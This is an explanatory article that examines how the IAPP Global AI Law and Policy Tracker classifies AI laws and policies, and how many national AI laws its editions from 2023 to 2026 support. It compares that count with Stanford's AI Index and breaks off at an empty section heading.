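# The IAPP Global AI Law and Policy Tracker and the count of national AI laws

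## What the IAPP tracker records and how it has grown

The Global AI Law and Policy Tracker is a table of how governments regulate artificial intelligence. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has published it since August 2023. Each entry covers one jurisdiction, which can be a country, the European Union or a territory such as Hong Kong. The entry lists the jurisdiction's AI laws and policies, the authorities in charge, other laws that affect AI, and some background.

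The tracker's table contains no total for national AI laws, so any "IAPP count" is a reader's own tally of the entries. Careful readers can reach different totals from the same edition because the entries mix statutes with bills, strategies and voluntary codes.

### Who makes the tracker, and for whom

The IAPP is a not-for-profit membership association founded in 2000. Its *Mission and background* describes the association as "policy neutral" and gives its mission as defining, promoting and improving the professions of privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility. The IAPP counts more than 100,000 professionals and has members in 155 countries. It also runs conferences and awards three professional certificates in privacy and one in AI governance. Certificate holders typically handle data protection, legal compliance or risk management for a company or public institution.

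The January 2026 edition of the IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* lists US federal measures on the grounds that they "could place a compliance or regulatory burden on private businesses". This suits compliance officers, who want early warning of bills, regulators' guidance and any privacy statute that might apply to an AI product. Someone counting AI laws needs a much narrower list and has to filter out the rest.

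IAPP staff and research fellows compile the table, and the names change often. The January 2024 edition of the IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* listed three contacts: a research lead, a fellow and Joe Jones, the research director. Two years later only Jones remained, alongside a new fellow, William Simpson. In the web version, Simpson, Denney and colleagues thank AI governance professionals for their input and invite readers to report missing information.

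Judging by the names given, the team is small for 29 legal systems, and some entries are probably more up to date than others. In January 2026, the entry for Bangladesh still opened with a national strategy for 2019 to 2024.

### Law, policy and the stages of a law

Binding law is a statute, regulation or decree that people must obey. Policy covers what a government announces without that force, such as a strategy, guideline or voluntary code. Australia's entry in the January 2026 edition of the IAPP tracker contains both. The country's industry department released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten guardrails in 2024, and its amended Privacy Act requires organisations to disclose when they make automated decisions.

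A law also moves through stages, and the EU's AI Act has gone from proposal to law during the life of the tracker. When the IAPP's *Global AI Legislation Tracker* (2023) came out, the European Commission, the Council and the Parliament were still negotiating the text. The EU formally adopted the Act in 2024. Sentinella's *Tracking evolving policy paradigms in a hallmark year for AI governance* (2024) records that it entered into force, or took legal effect, on 1 August of that year.

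A law in force may contain duties that start later. According to Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Council and the Parliament agreed in June 2026 to postpone the EU AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems. The Act still belongs in a count of laws in force.

Proposed laws sometimes fail. Canada's AI and Data Act was "anticipated" in the August 2023 edition, but by January 2026 the IAPP recorded that it had failed to pass the House of Commons. A count of proposals can therefore fall between editions even if no parliament has passed a law. The IAPP tags many laws "in force" or "draft", but neither tag fits a law that has passed but not yet taken effect.

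Finally, AI laws differ in scope. A comprehensive AI law is a statute about AI in general, and the EU's AI Act is the best-known example. A use-specific law, such as China's AI Labeling Rules, deals with one application or sector. According to Simpson's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, a February 2026 article on the latest update, these rules generally require service providers to put explicit and implicit labels on AI-generated content. Whether China "has an AI law" therefore depends on which kind of law is meant.

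### One entry, column by column: Brazil in January 2026

Brazil's entry in the IAPP's January 2026 edition takes up a single page and has the same four columns as every other.

The AI-specific column, headed "Specific AI governance law or policy", begins with the national AI Strategy. This is a policy document about ethical principles, research, training and cooperation between the public and private sectors. Next comes Bill 2338/2023, a comprehensive AI bill. The Senate had approved it, and the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had yet to review it. The bill would:

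- prohibit systems of "excessive risk";
- establish a regulatory body to enforce the law;
- make AI providers liable in civil law;
- require reports of significant security incidents;
- give individuals rights such as an explanation, protection from discrimination and the correction of biases.

The column ends with a July 2023 preliminary analysis of the bill and a final opinion on it, both from Brazil's data protection authority, the Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD). In the final opinion, the ANPD sought to align the bill with the country's data protection law.

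None of these four items is an enacted AI law, so on this evidence Brazil adds only one proposed law to a count of national AI laws. The bill has no "draft" tag, so readers have to infer its status from the sentence about the Senate.

The tracker's column of relevant authorities lists two for Brazil, the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation and the ANPD. A compliance officer can use the column to see which authorities to watch, but it is irrelevant to a count of laws.

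The IAPP lists five Brazilian laws under "Other relevant laws and policies", all tagged "in force": the General Data Protection Act, the Civil Rights Framework for the Internet, the Consumer Protection Code, the Copyright Law and the General Telecommunications Act. Some may well govern what an AI company does in Brazil, but none is about AI. A reader who counted every "in force" tag on the page would count five AI laws for Brazil instead of none.

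The column on the wider AI context lists Brazil as a party to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and says that Brazil has adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It also includes Brazil's part in the 2023 AI summit in the UK, a plan to invest 4 billion dollars in domestic AI, a memorandum with Nigeria, and an agreement between the ANPD and a development bank to try out an "experimental regulatory tool".

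The equivalent page from August 2023 already listed the bill, with the same five features in almost the same words. It also listed the AI Strategy, but under wider context rather than in the AI-specific column, and it named three other laws. Over the next two and a half years, the only change in Brazil's legislative position was one vote in the Senate, but its entry grew in every column except the list of authorities.

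### From 15 jurisdictions to 29

The IAPP has added jurisdictions over time and, comparing the three editions below, dropped none.

| Edition | Title | Jurisdictions | Newly listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Global AI Legislation Tracker | 15 | Americas: Brazil, Canada, US. Europe: EU, UK. Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates. Asia-Pacific: Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea |
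| January 2024 | Global AI Law and Policy Tracker | 24 | Argentina, Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Egypt, Indonesia, Mauritius, Peru, Taiwan |
| January 2026 | Global AI Law and Policy Tracker | 29 | Hong Kong, Kenya, Nigeria, Turkey, Vietnam |

The IAPP also updated the tracker in late 2024 and in mid-2025, so it may have added some of the five names in the last row before January 2026.

The edition of 25 August 2023 was the only one of the three with "legislation" in its title. It also listed each country's position in the Global AI Index, in which the news company Tortoise Media ranks nations by investment, innovation and implementation of AI. China ranked second, Canada fifth and Brazil thirty-fifth.

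The next edition brought the largest changes in design. It is dated January 2024 on its front page and February 2024, the date Sentinella uses, on its last. It replaced "legislation" with "law and policy" in the title, changed the heading of the AI-specific column from "law and policy" to "law or policy", and dropped the Tortoise rankings. The entries for Brazil and Australia now listed international commitments, such as the OECD principles and the UNESCO recommendation, in place of a rank. The introduction gives no reason for dropping the rankings, but they measured a country's strength in AI, not its laws, so their removal does not affect a count of laws.

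A new passage in that introduction helps explain the change of title. According to the IAPP, AI governance often, if not always, starts with a national strategy or ethics policy, and legislation comes later, if at all. Many of the new entries would have contained little if the tracker had covered only legislation.

The wider scope also changed existing entries. In August 2023 the IAPP wrote that Australia had no laws and policies specific to AI governance. The next edition dropped that sentence and described an AI Action Plan from 2021. A fuller entry therefore does not necessarily mean that a government has become more active.

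Later updates recorded more legislation. In late 2024, Sentinella listed the leading changes since February as the EU's AI Act, new rules in American states, and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, an international treaty. The Act also created the AI Office and the AI Board to help carry it out.

Sentinella's 2025 *Global AI law and policy trends update* described governments in the EU, Japan and the US as shifting their attention from managing risk to economic growth. But by then South Korea had signed its AI Basic Act into law, and Brazil's Senate had passed its AI bill.

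For the year before the January 2026 edition, Simpson lists South Korea's law, Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 and China's labelling rules as new legislation, and notes that the EU was considering a pause for part of its AI Act. Japan's light-touch law encourages companies to cooperate with government safety measures and lets the government name those that use AI to violate human rights. Simpson calls the South Korean statute the AI Framework Act, while Sentinella called it the AI Basic Act, so a careless count could easily include it twice.

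Updates can change an entry substantially. In early 2024, the US entry included President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The January 2026 edition records that President Trump had revoked that order, issued another to remove barriers to AI development and, in December 2025, signed one aimed at a moratorium on state AI laws. The document has also grown longer. Its last entry ends on page 27 in the early 2024 edition and on page 39 in the January 2026 edition, which covers five more jurisdictions.

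The IAPP does not seem to have published a newer full edition, as the tracker's current web page still refers readers to the February 2026 article for the latest comprehensive update. The IAPP may have updated individual entries online since then.

### Stated limits and access

The tracker does not cover every country, so a missing entry is not evidence that a country lacks an AI law. Every edition describes its coverage as a "subset of jurisdictions", and the first added that it was "not globally comprehensive" and left out some initiatives even in the countries it covered. Russia and South Africa have no entry in the January 2026 edition, and neither does Thailand, which launched an AI strategy in June 2026, according to Clifford Chance.

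The tracker's choice of which jurisdictions get an entry also hides some laws. The EU has one entry for all its member states, so a national AI statute in one of them would have no entry of its own. The US entry is explicitly federal. It mentions a few state laws, including the Colorado AI Act, but the IAPP keeps a separate tracker for state bills.

Each PDF edition has a world map that is easy to misread. According to a note beside it, the map shows which jurisdictions are in the tracker, not "the extent to which jurisdictions around the world are active" in AI legislation. On the last page of the 2024 and 2026 editions, the IAPP disclaims all warranties, including any warranty of accuracy, and says that nothing in the document is legal advice. Such wording is routine for a free legal reference, but it means that a tag such as "in force" needs checking against the law itself.

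None of the three editions gives a total number of laws, bills or countries that have either. The IAPP's articles accompanying the updates of late 2024, mid-2025 and January 2026 discuss trends and individual laws, but the publicly available parts give no total either.

The rest of those articles are for IAPP members only, as is the current web version of the tracker, which consists of a chart, a map and a directory. Some PDF editions are free to read. The law firm Skadden hosts the August 2023 edition, Masaryk University in the Czech Republic hosts the one from early 2024, and the January 2026 PDF is also free. A reader without a membership can therefore repeat a count for those three dates.

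## How the tracker decides that a law is about AI

Counting AI laws from the tracker requires knowing what puts an item in the AI-specific column, but neither the tracker's web page nor any of its three editions defines "specific". The closest thing to a definition is a list of four kinds of effort in the introduction to the January 2026 edition: comprehensive legislation, legislation for specific use cases, national strategies or policies, and voluntary guidelines and standards. The IAPP used the same list in early 2024, but its August 2023 list did not include strategies.

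Readers have to infer the global tracker's rule from where the compilers put each item, but some other trackers have written rules. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, runs a rival tracker of measures that impose obligations on AI systems or related technologies, such as automated decision tools. It leaves out measures that merely mention AI, such as a federal cost-savings plan that refers to AI applications. The IAPP also has a written scope for its separate tracker of US state bills, which focuses on bills that cut across sectors and apply to private organisations.

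### What the AI-specific column contains

The IAPP used the word "specific" more strictly in the tracker's first edition than in the latest one. In August 2023 it said that India, like Australia, had no laws or policies specific to AI governance. The same cell described a proposed Digital India Act that would regulate high-risk AI systems, and the tracker listed India's national AI strategy under wider context. By January 2026 the IAPP had moved the strategy into the AI-specific column and removed the statement that India had no such laws or policies.

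The column now mixes documents of very different weight. Kenya's entry lists a national strategy, a draft code of practice from the Bureau of Standards, and a draft bill proposed by the Robotics Society of Kenya. Peru's entry lists two enacted laws and a strategy. The entry for the United Arab Emirates includes a charter, a self-assessment tool and an "AI coding license".

The tracker uses status tags inconsistently. The entries for China and the US tag each law, but those for the EU, Japan, South Korea and Peru describe enacted laws in prose, without a tag. A reader who searched the AI-specific column for the "in force" tag would therefore miss the EU's AI Act.

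In practice, the "in force" tag seems to mean "current", and it doesn't mean that a document is binding. Under "other relevant laws", the IAPP gives the tag to the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and to a cyber security strategy from Mauritius. The EU entry also has two rarer tags, "enacted" for a new product liability directive and "dropped" for the AI Liability Directive.

### China's entry in January 2026

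China's entry shows how much these habits matter, because it has one of the longest lists of tagged items in the column. The IAPP introduces the list by saying China has several national laws in place, all for specific uses of AI. Eight items are tagged "in force" and one is a draft.

| Item | Tag | Binding law? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions | In force | Yes |
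| Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | In force | Yes |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | In force | Yes |
| AI guidelines and summary of regulations | In force | No |
| Scientific and Technological Ethics Review Regulation | In force | Yes |
| Next Generation AI Development Plan | In force | No |
| Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content | In force | Yes |
| Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology | In force | Yes |
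| Measures for Ethical Management Services of AI Science and Technology | Draft | Not yet |

In August 2023 the IAPP listed the Next Generation AI Development Plan, a 2017 policy document, only under wider context. It now also lists the plan in the AI-specific column.

The item "AI guidelines and summary of regulations" does not seem to be a law. Its links appear to lead to two news articles, one from Bloomberg and one from TIME. The Bloomberg article is about the final version of China's generative AI rules, which already have their own line in the list, so counting this item would count those rules twice.

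Without these two items, China has six binding laws in force and one draft. The number in force falls to five if the ethics review regulation is also excluded, since its title covers science and technology in general. Further down the column, the IAPP also lists three national standards on generative AI security, so counting every bullet point would give twelve.

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a paper on how to classify AI regulation, says that China's rules on recommender systems and generative algorithms come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which issues them under broader statutes. A count of acts passed by a legislature would leave these rules out, but any count of binding law should include them because companies have to follow them. Under the generative AI measures, for example, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service.

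### Cases at the edge of the column

Six laws in the January 2026 edition make it possible to try out some guesses about the IAPP's rule.

The AI-specific column includes at least one law that is not national. The UAE's entry lists Regulation 10 of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial zone, on processing personal data through autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. So the fact that Shenzhen is a Chinese city, not a country, does not by itself explain why its regulation to promote its AI industry is under "other relevant laws".

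Whether a rule covers a single sector does not seem to decide which column it goes in. Mauritius's rules on robotic and AI-enabled financial advice and Nigeria's rule on robo-advice, or automated investment advice, are under "other relevant laws". But the AI-specific column includes Singapore's principles for AI in the financial sector. It also includes Peru's Law 32082, which concerns the use of new technology "like AI" in consular offices, a much narrower field than finance.

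A rule about private business fails as well. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds only federal bodies, and the IAPP treats it as AI-specific.

Most entries fit a loose reading in which an item counts as AI-specific if the compilers see it as part of a government's response to AI, regardless of its legal force, where it applies or whom it binds. This reading does not explain the entries for Mauritius, whose rules have AI in their title, Taiwan, where draft guidelines on generative AI are listed under "other relevant laws", or the UK, whose AI bill appears in both columns.

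Some of these placements are probably accidents, since the team is small and changes often. Anyone counting laws should therefore not assume that someone has checked the column's classifications for consistency.

### Three tests a counter could use

Someone counting AI laws can replace the IAPP's judgement with an explicit test. The simplest test is whether the title contains "AI" or "artificial intelligence". A second is whether AI is the law's main subject, so that little of the law would remain without it. The broadest is whether the law contains any duty that applies to AI, whatever else it covers.

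The table applies the tests to the six cases. The answers are based on the tracker's titles and summaries, so a close reading of the laws could change some answers.

| Law | Column in the tracker | AI in the title? | AI as main subject? | Any duty that applies to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru: Law 32082 | AI-specific | Unclear, listed by number only | No | Probably |
| Dubai financial centre: Regulation 10 | AI-specific | No | Probably | Yes |
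| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | AI-specific | No | Depends on the definition of AI | Yes |
| Mauritius: rules on robotic and AI-enabled advice | Other relevant laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shenzhen: AI industry promotion regulation | Other relevant laws | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Nigeria: rule on robo-advice | Other relevant laws | No | Depends on the definition of AI | Probably |

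The title test almost reverses the tracker's own sorting. The two laws that clearly pass are both listed under "other relevant laws", and none of the three listed as AI-specific clearly passes. The test's advantage is that two people who apply it will nearly always agree. But the result depends on how a title is worded and translated, and the test misses laws whose titles use terms such as "algorithm" or "deep synthesis" instead. Of China's six binding laws in force, only the measures on generative AI and on labelling would pass.

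The main-subject test comes closer to what people usually mean by an AI law. It keeps five of China's six and drops Peru's consular law, which mentions AI only as an example of new technology. But anyone applying the test must first decide what AI is, and definitions differ on whether it includes software that follows fixed, hand-written rules, as some robo-advisers and automated decision systems do.

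The duty test is far too broad for a count of AI laws. According to New Zealand's AI-specific column, the Privacy Act 2020 applies to AI systems, so it would pass. All eight US statutes under "other relevant laws", most of which deal with discrimination or credit, might pass too. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* reports that US agencies have explained how two of them, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, can apply to AI.

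China's total would rise from six to at least nine, because the generative AI measures rely on the country's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information for their penalties.

The main-subject test is the best of the three for counting national AI laws, provided that the count includes only laws that are binding and national. Anyone who uses it should publish their decisions on borderline cases along with the total.

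### A more systematic alternative

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* avoids a single yes-or-no question. The paper considers only binding, government-led measures and describes each one on eleven dimensions:

- whether the measure has become law;
- whether it is new law for AI or an adaptation of existing law;
- how mature the jurisdiction's other digital laws are;
- whether it reaches industry, government or individuals;
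- how authorities enforce it;
- what sanctions they can impose;
- how standards, audits and technical expertise put it into practice;
- how far it aligns with international frameworks;
- whether civil society and companies took part in drafting it;
- whether its duties apply before release or only after harm;
- whether it targets a type of technology or particular applications.

The paper's second dimension, novelty, is the closest to the tracker's "specific". It would separate an AI statute from a law like Australia's amended Privacy Act, which the IAPP describes in the AI-specific column because it now covers automated decisions. The reach dimension would show that Canada's directive applies only to government, without requiring whoever counts the laws to decide whether such a rule is really an AI law.

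The researchers interviewed regulators and independent experts, then coded five measures. They mainly found that measures labeled "AI regulation" differ widely in scope and force.

| Measure | Breadth | Main target | Enforcement | Status in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Across sectors | Applications, plus general-purpose models | Largely central | Adopted |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Sector by sector | Powerful AI models | Spread across agencies | Revoked in January 2025 |
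| Canada's AI and Data Act | Across sectors | High-impact applications | Largely central | Stalled |
| China's generative AI measures | Between the two | Generative AI | Highly central | Adopted |
| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Across sectors | Applications, plus general-purpose models | Spread across agencies | Passed by the Senate only |

All five contain some duties that apply before an AI system's release, and the EU and China rely on them most. According to the paper, companies had more influence than civil society on most of the measures. In Canada, for instance, 216 of the 253 stakeholders in the consultation came from business.

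The method has weaknesses for counting laws. The paper's cases were chosen partly for their legally binding requirements, but only the EU and Chinese measures were law when it was published. Coding also takes judgement. Canada's bill, for example, is described in the main text as covering general-purpose AI but in the appendix as not directly targeting any such technology. Coding the five cases took interviews and repeated reviews, so coding all 29 jurisdictions the same way would be a large project. Someone counting laws could still use the dimensions of status, novelty and reach, which need less outside information than the others.

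### Why a loose column suits practitioners

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns that using the term "AI regulation" loosely can give the public a false sense of safety, because people may mistake voluntary guidelines for legal protection. The warning applies less to the tracker, because its column is headed "law or policy" and its readers are mostly professionals.

Those readers need to know everything that applies to their organisation, and much of it is not AI law. According to the IAPP, Hong Kong governs AI through existing sectoral law and various frameworks, and the UK relies on existing sectoral laws. A column that listed only enacted AI statutes might be empty for both, although companies there have many duties.

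The IAPP notes in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a companion series of country overviews, that few jurisdictions have rules specific to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Most rely on existing legal frameworks.

Voluntary documents can also give early warning of binding ones. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* traces parts of the EU's AI Act to ethics guidelines from 2019. A company that ignored the guidelines because they were not law would have had less time to prepare for the Act.

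The consequences of an error also depend on how someone uses the tracker. If the IAPP puts the Mauritian rules in the wrong column, a compliance officer in Mauritius will still find them on the same page, but someone who counts only the AI-specific column will miss them. If the IAPP left the rules out for failing a strict test, the officer might miss them too.

A broad list can still show which items are binding. In the US entry, the IAPP separates acts and bills from nonbinding frameworks and government initiatives. This makes the entry no less useful to practitioners and leaves much less sorting for anyone counting laws. Most other entries have no such headings, so anyone counting laws has to sort the items one by one.

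## Counting enacted and proposed laws, August 2023 to January 2026

By January 2026, four of the tracker's 29 jurisdictions had enacted a comprehensive AI law: the EU, Japan, Peru and South Korea. The first edition, from August 2023, listed none. Part of the increase comes from wider coverage, since Peru's law is older than the tracker but the first edition did not cover Peru. Among the 15 jurisdictions that the IAPP has covered from the start, the number rose from zero to three.

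These numbers and those below are an independent count based on the tracker's entries, not the IAPP's own figures.

### The counting rule

A law counts if it is binding, applies throughout the jurisdiction and has AI as its main subject. Applying this to the entries takes some further decisions:

- A law counts from its enactment, even if its duties start later.
- It counts in whichever column the IAPP has put it. This brings in Mauritius's rules on AI-enabled financial advice.
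- A government's instructions to its own departments do not count. This leaves out Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and US executive orders.
- A law does not count if it is about AI only on a broad definition, as with Nigeria's rule on robo-advice.
- A proposal counts if a lawmaker has introduced it or a public body has issued it as a draft statute.

The last point excludes Indonesia, whose government announced in January 2025 that it was developing AI regulation, because the tracker lists no text for it. It also excludes Kenya, where the only draft bill comes from a private society. The count also leaves out India's proposed Digital India Act, which would replace a general information technology law from 2000, because AI is only part of its subject.

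Two other proposals in the January 2026 edition are harder to classify. The European Commission has proposed changes to the AI Act, which the count already includes. China has draft measures on AI ethics, which would be a regulator's rule rather than a statute. Counting the Chinese draft would raise the number of jurisdictions with a pending proposal from 11 to 12.

### Totals by edition

The table compares the first edition with the January 2026 edition, which appears twice to show the fixed panel separately.

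| Jurisdictions with | August 2023, all 15 | January 2026, same 15 | January 2026, all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comprehensive AI law | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Only narrower AI laws | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| An AI bill or draft statute pending | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| None of these | 9 | 7 | 12 |

Each column adds up to one more than the number of jurisdictions because the US has both narrower laws and pending bills.

Two jurisdictions, China and the US, have only narrower laws in both editions, and the full 2026 list adds a third, Mauritius. Five jurisdictions had pending proposals in August 2023: Brazil, Canada, the EU, South Korea and the US. In January 2026, four jurisdictions in the fixed panel had pending proposals: Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the UK and the US.

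The January 2024 edition has no column and serves here only to date changes. The fixed panel's total was still zero then, because all three of its comprehensive laws came later. The IAPP reported at the time that the EU's institutions had reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023 but had not yet adopted it.

Counting jurisdictions understates the growth, because China counts once however many rules it issues. Counted individually, the laws in the fixed panel rose from six in August 2023 to eleven in January 2026. The first six were three Chinese regulations, on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, and three US statutes, on AI training, a national AI initiative and the government's own use of AI. The five additions are the three comprehensive laws and China's measures on labelling and facial recognition. One law each from Peru and Mauritius brings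 the total for all 29 jurisdictions to 13.

The US figure excludes the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the IAPP lists as AI-specific and in force. It targets intimate images published without consent, whether real or AI-generated, so most of the law would remain if the AI provisions were removed. Including it would add one to both 2026 totals.

### New laws and new coverage

The number of jurisdictions with a pending proposal rose from 5 to 11, but in the fixed panel it fell from 5 to 4. The other seven of the 11 are Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Nigeria, Taiwan, Turkey and Vietnam, all of which the IAPP added after the first edition.

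It would be wrong to conclude that nothing happened in those seven. Most of their listed bills are newer than the first edition:

- Chile introduced its current bill in May 2024.
- Turkey's parliament received one that summer.
- Argentina's congress began debating a bill modelled on the EU's AI Act in August 2024, and a second, on personal data in AI systems, followed a year later.
- Nigeria's House of Representatives introduced a bill in late 2024.
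- Vietnam's science ministry released a draft in September 2025.

The January 2024 edition provides a partial check. It listed no AI bill for Argentina or Colombia, so both countries' totals rose while the IAPP was already covering them. Chile's parliament, by contrast, was already discussing an earlier bill. The IAPP cites commentators who call Nigeria's 2024 bill the third of its kind.

AI bills therefore spread to more countries, but probably by less than the jump from 5 to 11 suggests. Nobody can measure the spread from the tracker alone, because the first edition has no starting figure for these seven.

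### Is Peru's law comprehensive?

Peru's Law 31814 dates from July 2023, a month before the tracker's first edition, but the IAPP did not cover Peru until January 2024. If it had covered Peru from the start, the count of comprehensive laws would have begun at one instead of zero, and the increase to January 2026 would have been three on either basis.

It is less certain whether Peru's law belongs in the count. According to the IAPP, the law balances promoting innovation with safeguards for fundamental rights, and it follows seven principles: nondiscrimination, privacy, human oversight, transparency, sustainability, accountability and respect for intellectual property. None of these is limited to one sector or use. Peru's law therefore qualifies if a comprehensive AI law is any statute about AI in general.

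The IAPP may not count Peru's law as a comprehensive national AI law. Its South Korean entry calls that country's AI Basic Act the "second-enacted national AI comprehensive regulatory law" and then compares it with the EU's AI Act. The natural reading is that the EU's act was the first. But the EU is not a nation, so the first could be Peru's law.

The word "regulatory" may explain the difference. The IAPP's summary of the EU act covers banned systems and requirements for high-risk ones, and its summary of the South Korean act covers labelling, notice to users and measures for high-risk systems. Its summary of Peru's law includes only the principles. That summary may understate the law, because the link beside it appears to lead to a law firm's article on the approval of implementing regulations, which often contain concrete duties.

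Anyone who excludes Peru because its law imposes too few duties would also have to consider excluding Japan. The strongest measure the IAPP mentions in Japan's light-touch law is publicly naming companies. A count limited to laws with a fuller set of duties would include only the EU and South Korea.

The defensible range for January 2026 is therefore two to four. Four is the better count of jurisdictions with a general AI statute, and two is closer to the number that regulate AI companies in some detail.

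### What happened to the proposals of 2023

The first edition of the IAPP tracker listed ten AI proposals that meet the counting rule, including one in the column of other relevant laws. Two of the ten had become law by January 2026.

| Proposal in August 2023 | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | In force |
| South Korea: comprehensive AI act | Enacted |
| Brazil: comprehensive AI bill | Passed by the Senate, awaiting the lower house |
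| Canada: AI and Data Act | Failed |
| EU: AI Liability Directive | Dropped |
| US: five federal bills | No longer listed |

Comprehensive bills fared better than the rest, with two of four enacted and another still pending. The emphasis of South Korea's bill changed before it passed. In 2023 the IAPP described a plan to let developers use AI technology without government approval, subject to some reliability measures. The enacted law places obligations on companies regardless of their place in the AI supply chain.

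The five US bills would have dealt with algorithmic accountability, a national AI commission, a regulator for digital platforms, technological competition and the government's use of automated systems. All had lapsed by January 2025, because bills in Congress expire at the end of each two-year term. The January 2026 edition lists two others instead, the CREATE AI Act and the NO FAKES Act. Both editions therefore list pending US bills, but they have none in common.

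In August 2023 and again in January 2024, the IAPP wrote that Chinese lawmakers were drafting a comprehensive AI regulation. The January 2026 edition no longer mentions this plan, which had not become a bill.

Japan, by contrast, enacted a general AI statute less than two years after the first edition, which had listed no Japanese bill and described the government as preferring nonbinding guidance. Pending bills are a poor guide to which countries will legislate next, at least in a group this small.

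The proposals pending in January 2026 also differed greatly in their chances of passing. Brazil's had passed one chamber, and the executive had approved Taiwan's. The UK government had delayed its plans to regulate AI, and the listed bill was one reintroduced in the House of Lords. The IAPP notes that such bills rarely become law. In Nigeria, the 2024 bill seems to have stalled, but lawmakers signalled in early 2026 that a broader bill on the digital economy might pass. Saudi Arabia's draft is narrower than most and would create "data embassies", data centres operating under another country's law.

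### Out-of-date labels

Three of the eleven items in the AI-specific column of the August 2023 edition had a wrong or missing status tag. The IAPP tagged four items as in force (two Chinese and two American) and six as drafts, and left one untagged.

The clearest error was that the first edition tagged China's deep synthesis rules, which cover deepfakes and similar synthetic media, as a draft when they were already law. It linked to a consultation text from January 2022. Five months later, the IAPP changed the tag to "in force" and linked to a Library of Congress notice about the rules taking effect, which dated from April 2023, before the tracker's launch.

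Two American entries had similar problems. The AI Training Act had no tag, but the IAPP later marked it as in force, with a link to a bill from the Congress that ended in January 2023, so it must have passed before then. The Algorithmic Accountability Act had a "draft" tag but linked to a bill from the same Congress, so that version had already lapsed.

These corrections change the August 2023 column from four laws in force and six live drafts to six laws in force and four live drafts. The count of jurisdictions doesn't change, because China and the US both had other laws in force and the US had other bills. But someone who compared the raw tags over time would record the deep synthesis rules as a new law in late 2023.

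The January 2026 edition probably has errors of the same kind. Its EU entry refers to the third draft of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, although the final version appears to have come out in July 2025. The code is voluntary and does not affect the count.

The IAPP describes Taiwan's AI Basic Act as a draft that the executive had approved, and Vietnam's AI law as a ministry draft from September 2025. Both legislatures appear to have passed these laws in December 2025. If official records confirm this, the number of comprehensive laws in January 2026 rises from four to six, and the number of jurisdictions with a pending proposal falls from 11 to 9.

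Other entries are more current. The US entry includes an executive order from December 2025, and the Nigerian entry includes events from early 2026. A recent cover date therefore doesn't guarantee that the IAPP has rechecked every bill.

The count also leaves out Vietnam's enacted Law on Digital Technology Industry, which classifies AI by risk and sets transparency requirements, because it covers the digital industry as a whole. Under a looser test, Vietnam would have had a binding AI law even without its separate AI statute.

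### Laws outside the tracker and changes since January 2026

The IAPP tracker omits some national laws because the countries that passed them have no entry of their own. Kazakhstan, El Salvador and Italy all appear to have passed general AI statutes in 2025. The tracker does not cover the first two, and it covers Italy only through the EU.

Whether an Italian AI statute raises the total depends on the counting method. It adds nothing to a count of jurisdictions that treats the EU as one, because the EU already has a comprehensive law. Italy does add one to a count of countries with their own AI statute, though the EU arguably drops out of that count.

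| Basis for the January 2026 total | Comprehensive AI laws |
|---|---|
| Only laws with a fuller set of duties | 2 |
| The tracker's entries as they stand | 4 |
| Adding Taiwan and Vietnam | 6 |
| Also adding Kazakhstan and El Salvador | 8 |
| Also adding Italy | 9 |

The last three rows are provisional because the dates and contents of these five laws need checking against official texts. They are also not a world total, since other countries outside the tracker may have passed AI laws. Even so, the table shows that stale entries and missing countries could affect the count more than any dispute about Peru.

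The count stops in January 2026. The EU later agreed to postpone some of the AI Act's deadlines, but this does not change the count. A repeal would lower the total, and the passage of any pending bill could raise it. The first places to check for a current figure are the 11 jurisdictions with pending proposals.

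## Why Stanford's AI Index and the OECD report larger numbers

Stanford University's AI Index counted 204 AI-related laws passed between 2016 and 2024, while the independent count from the IAPP tracker reached 13 by January 2026. Most of the gap comes from how each count defines an AI law. The AI Index included any law it found that contained the words "artificial intelligence", whereas the count from the tracker includes only laws whose main subject is AI. The AI Index also searched four times as many places. The OECD's database is broader still because it records government policies of every kind.

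### How the AI Index counted laws until 2025

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index every year. The policy chapter of *The 2023 AI Index Report* (2023) covered legislative records from around the world and appears to have counted 123 laws in 127 countries.

The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the fullest account of the older method:

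1. The team searched the websites of parliaments in 114 countries, Hong Kong and Macao for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. The search covered the full text of bills.
2. It kept bills that a national legislature had passed and that had become law since 2016.
3. It removed laws that a country had since repealed.
4. It counted each remaining law once, however many AI provisions the law contained.
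5. If an amendment had added AI to an older law, the team generally used the year of the amendment.

The method excluded agencies' regulations, technical standards and anything adopted by a supranational body such as the EU. Of the tracker's four comprehensive AI laws, only South Korea's could be among the 204. The EU's AI Act is supranational, the search did not cover Peru, and Japan passed its law in 2025, too late to be counted.

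The team did not always follow its own rules. One of its examples for 2024 is a Belgian royal decree that set up an advisory committee on AI, although a royal decree is normally an act of the executive.

### A law can count for one mention of AI

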